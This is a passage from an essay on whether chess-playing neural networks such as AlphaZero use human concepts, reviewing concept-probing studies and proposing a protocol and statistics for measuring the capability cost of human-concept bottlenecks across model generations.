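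DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human concepts in its network. One test used a weighted sum of activations to predict the overall score that Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation function assigns to a position. From about 64,000 training steps onwards, the prediction explained more than 75% of the variance in that score at the tenth of the network's 20 layers.

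This is good evidence that AlphaZero contains much of what the human evaluation contains, but a bottleneck requires human concepts to contain much of what AlphaZero uses. A network with every human concept and a thousand others would do just as well on this test, and could still lose most of its strength if restricted to the human ones.

McGrath and colleagues also fitted a simple formula that predicts AlphaZero's own evaluation from human concepts, which is the direction that matters for a bottleneck. When the formula used only the difference in the number of each type of piece, the fitted piece values approached the conventional ones after 128,000 steps. In a second version with six broader concepts, material became important at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. The weights show which concepts matter to the prediction, but measuring lost capability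 would require knowing how well AlphaZero would play if it used the formula's scores.

Training checkpoints allow a small version of the generations test, since later checkpoints play better. The checkpoint at 128,000 steps was 123 to 152 Elo points stronger than the one at 64,000, depending on the openings. Over that period, the Stockfish score became somewhat easier to predict from the activations before levelling off, but predictions of Stockfish's material score got worse in the later layers after about 100,000 steps. So greater strength didn't make human concepts uniformly harder to find, at least in this range.

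McGrath and colleagues examined the most extreme 0.05% of prediction errors and found 12 positions where the prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score was. Black's queen could be captured in all 12. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because its search will play them out, while AlphaZero's network has to account for some of them in advance. A high average score had hidden this consistent difference. Better human concepts wouldn't necessarily remove it, because it came from how the engines divide the work between evaluation and search.

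Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues argue in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* that a chess model becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable. They tested a transformer with 270 million parameters and detected concepts such as knight outposts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but typically only 50% to 65% by layer 15 of 18. The decline occurs within a single model, so it isn't a trend across generations of models. The model may already have used the concepts before its deeper layers. McGrath and colleagues saw similar declines for threats in AlphaZero and thought the network might use the information and then discard it, or encode it in a more complex form.

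Human vocabularies can also expand. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts that people might not have. They kept only those that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new puzzles. Their scores rose by 6 to 42 percentage points.

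Each grandmaster saw only 36 to 48 puzzles, so the smallest improvement could be a single puzzle. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the format. The experiment still suggests that some of a stronger system's concepts can be taught, at least to experts. It doesn't show how much strength an engine would recover if those concepts were added to its vocabulary. The candidate concepts that failed the filter don't show this either, because a concept that is hard to teach to a weaker network might be easy to teach to a person, or the reverse.

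No recent engine provides a newer list of concepts to test. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of another chess-playing network, uses the evaluation terms from Stockfish 8 (2016) and notes that no newer interpretable evaluation exists.

### A protocol for measuring the trend

A credible test needs constrained and unconstrained models in at least three generations. With tenfold steps in compute, three generations span a factor of 100, while the two model families in the Steerling-8B study overlap across a factor of 10. In each generation, the experimenter would train all four models in the four-way comparison and keep the bottleneck's position and width consistent relative to the network. If the capability loss from the learned bottleneck grows as fast as the loss from human concepts, the problem is the bottleneck rather than the vocabulary.

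The experimenter should also fix the amount of tuning in advance, for example at 20 trial runs per model type in every generation. Stockfish's classical mode lost 20 Elo points within months of the network's arrival, even though the concepts people understand had not changed. If the training recipe improves between generations, the experimenter also has to use the new recipe for the unconstrained scaling curve.

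Training requires the most compute. Training four models at each of three scales takes about 4.4 times the compute of training one model at the largest scale, not counting tuning and repeated runs. That is feasible for small research models but hard to justify for frontier ones, so the first convincing trend will probably come from models well below the frontier.

The meaning of a falling matched-compute fraction depends on whether the vocabulary is fixed or expanding. With a fixed vocabulary, the fraction will eventually fall unless the vocabulary is complete for the task, so a fall doesn't show that models are outgrowing human concepts in general, only that they are outgrowing that vocabulary.

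Measuring with an expanding vocabulary comes closer to answering the question most people care about, but it needs a fixed rule for adding concepts. For example, a concept might qualify if, after reading its definition and practising for ten minutes, people can recognise it in new examples with 90% accuracy. The rule should specify who these people are, since a grandmaster may be able to learn concepts that others can't. Without a fixed rule, the vocabulary could fill up with machine features that have plausible names, and the capability cost would appear to vanish.

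The experimenter should report the vocabulary size and the hours of human work alongside the loss. Suppose the gap falls as the vocabulary size to the power −0.1. Keeping the matched-compute fraction at 0.5 in the invented family would then require each generation to have about 32 times as many concepts as the last. A list of 33,000 concepts would have to grow to about a million, then 33 million, then a billion in the fourth generation. If the exponent were −0.5, the list would only have to double each time, reaching about 260,000 in the fourth generation. Nobody has measured this exponent for human concepts in a language model, and it may matter more than any single figure for today's cost.

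The main result should be the change per generation in the logarithm of the matched-compute fraction, with an uncertainty interval. Experimenters should choose this measure before seeing the data, because choosing the unit afterwards could make the same results show a rising or falling capability cost. They should also report the gap in nats, the share of added loss from the worst-affected tokens, and success on newly solved tasks.

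Small errors in the measured loss can greatly change how certain the estimated trend is. If an experimenter measures the constant gap of 0.05 nats in the first three generations with a standard error of 0.005 each time, the estimated fall in the matched-compute fraction is about 25% per generation, with a 95% interval from 15% to 34%. With a standard error of 0.02 nats, the interval runs from a fall of 54% to a rise of 23%, so the same three generations couldn't show whether the cost was growing. Repeating runs with different random seeds would reduce the error, and the largest models need this most because each hundredth of a nat corresponds to more compute there. The slope of a straight line fitted to three evenly spaced generations depends only on the two end points, and the middle one is useful only for checking whether a straight line is a reasonable description.
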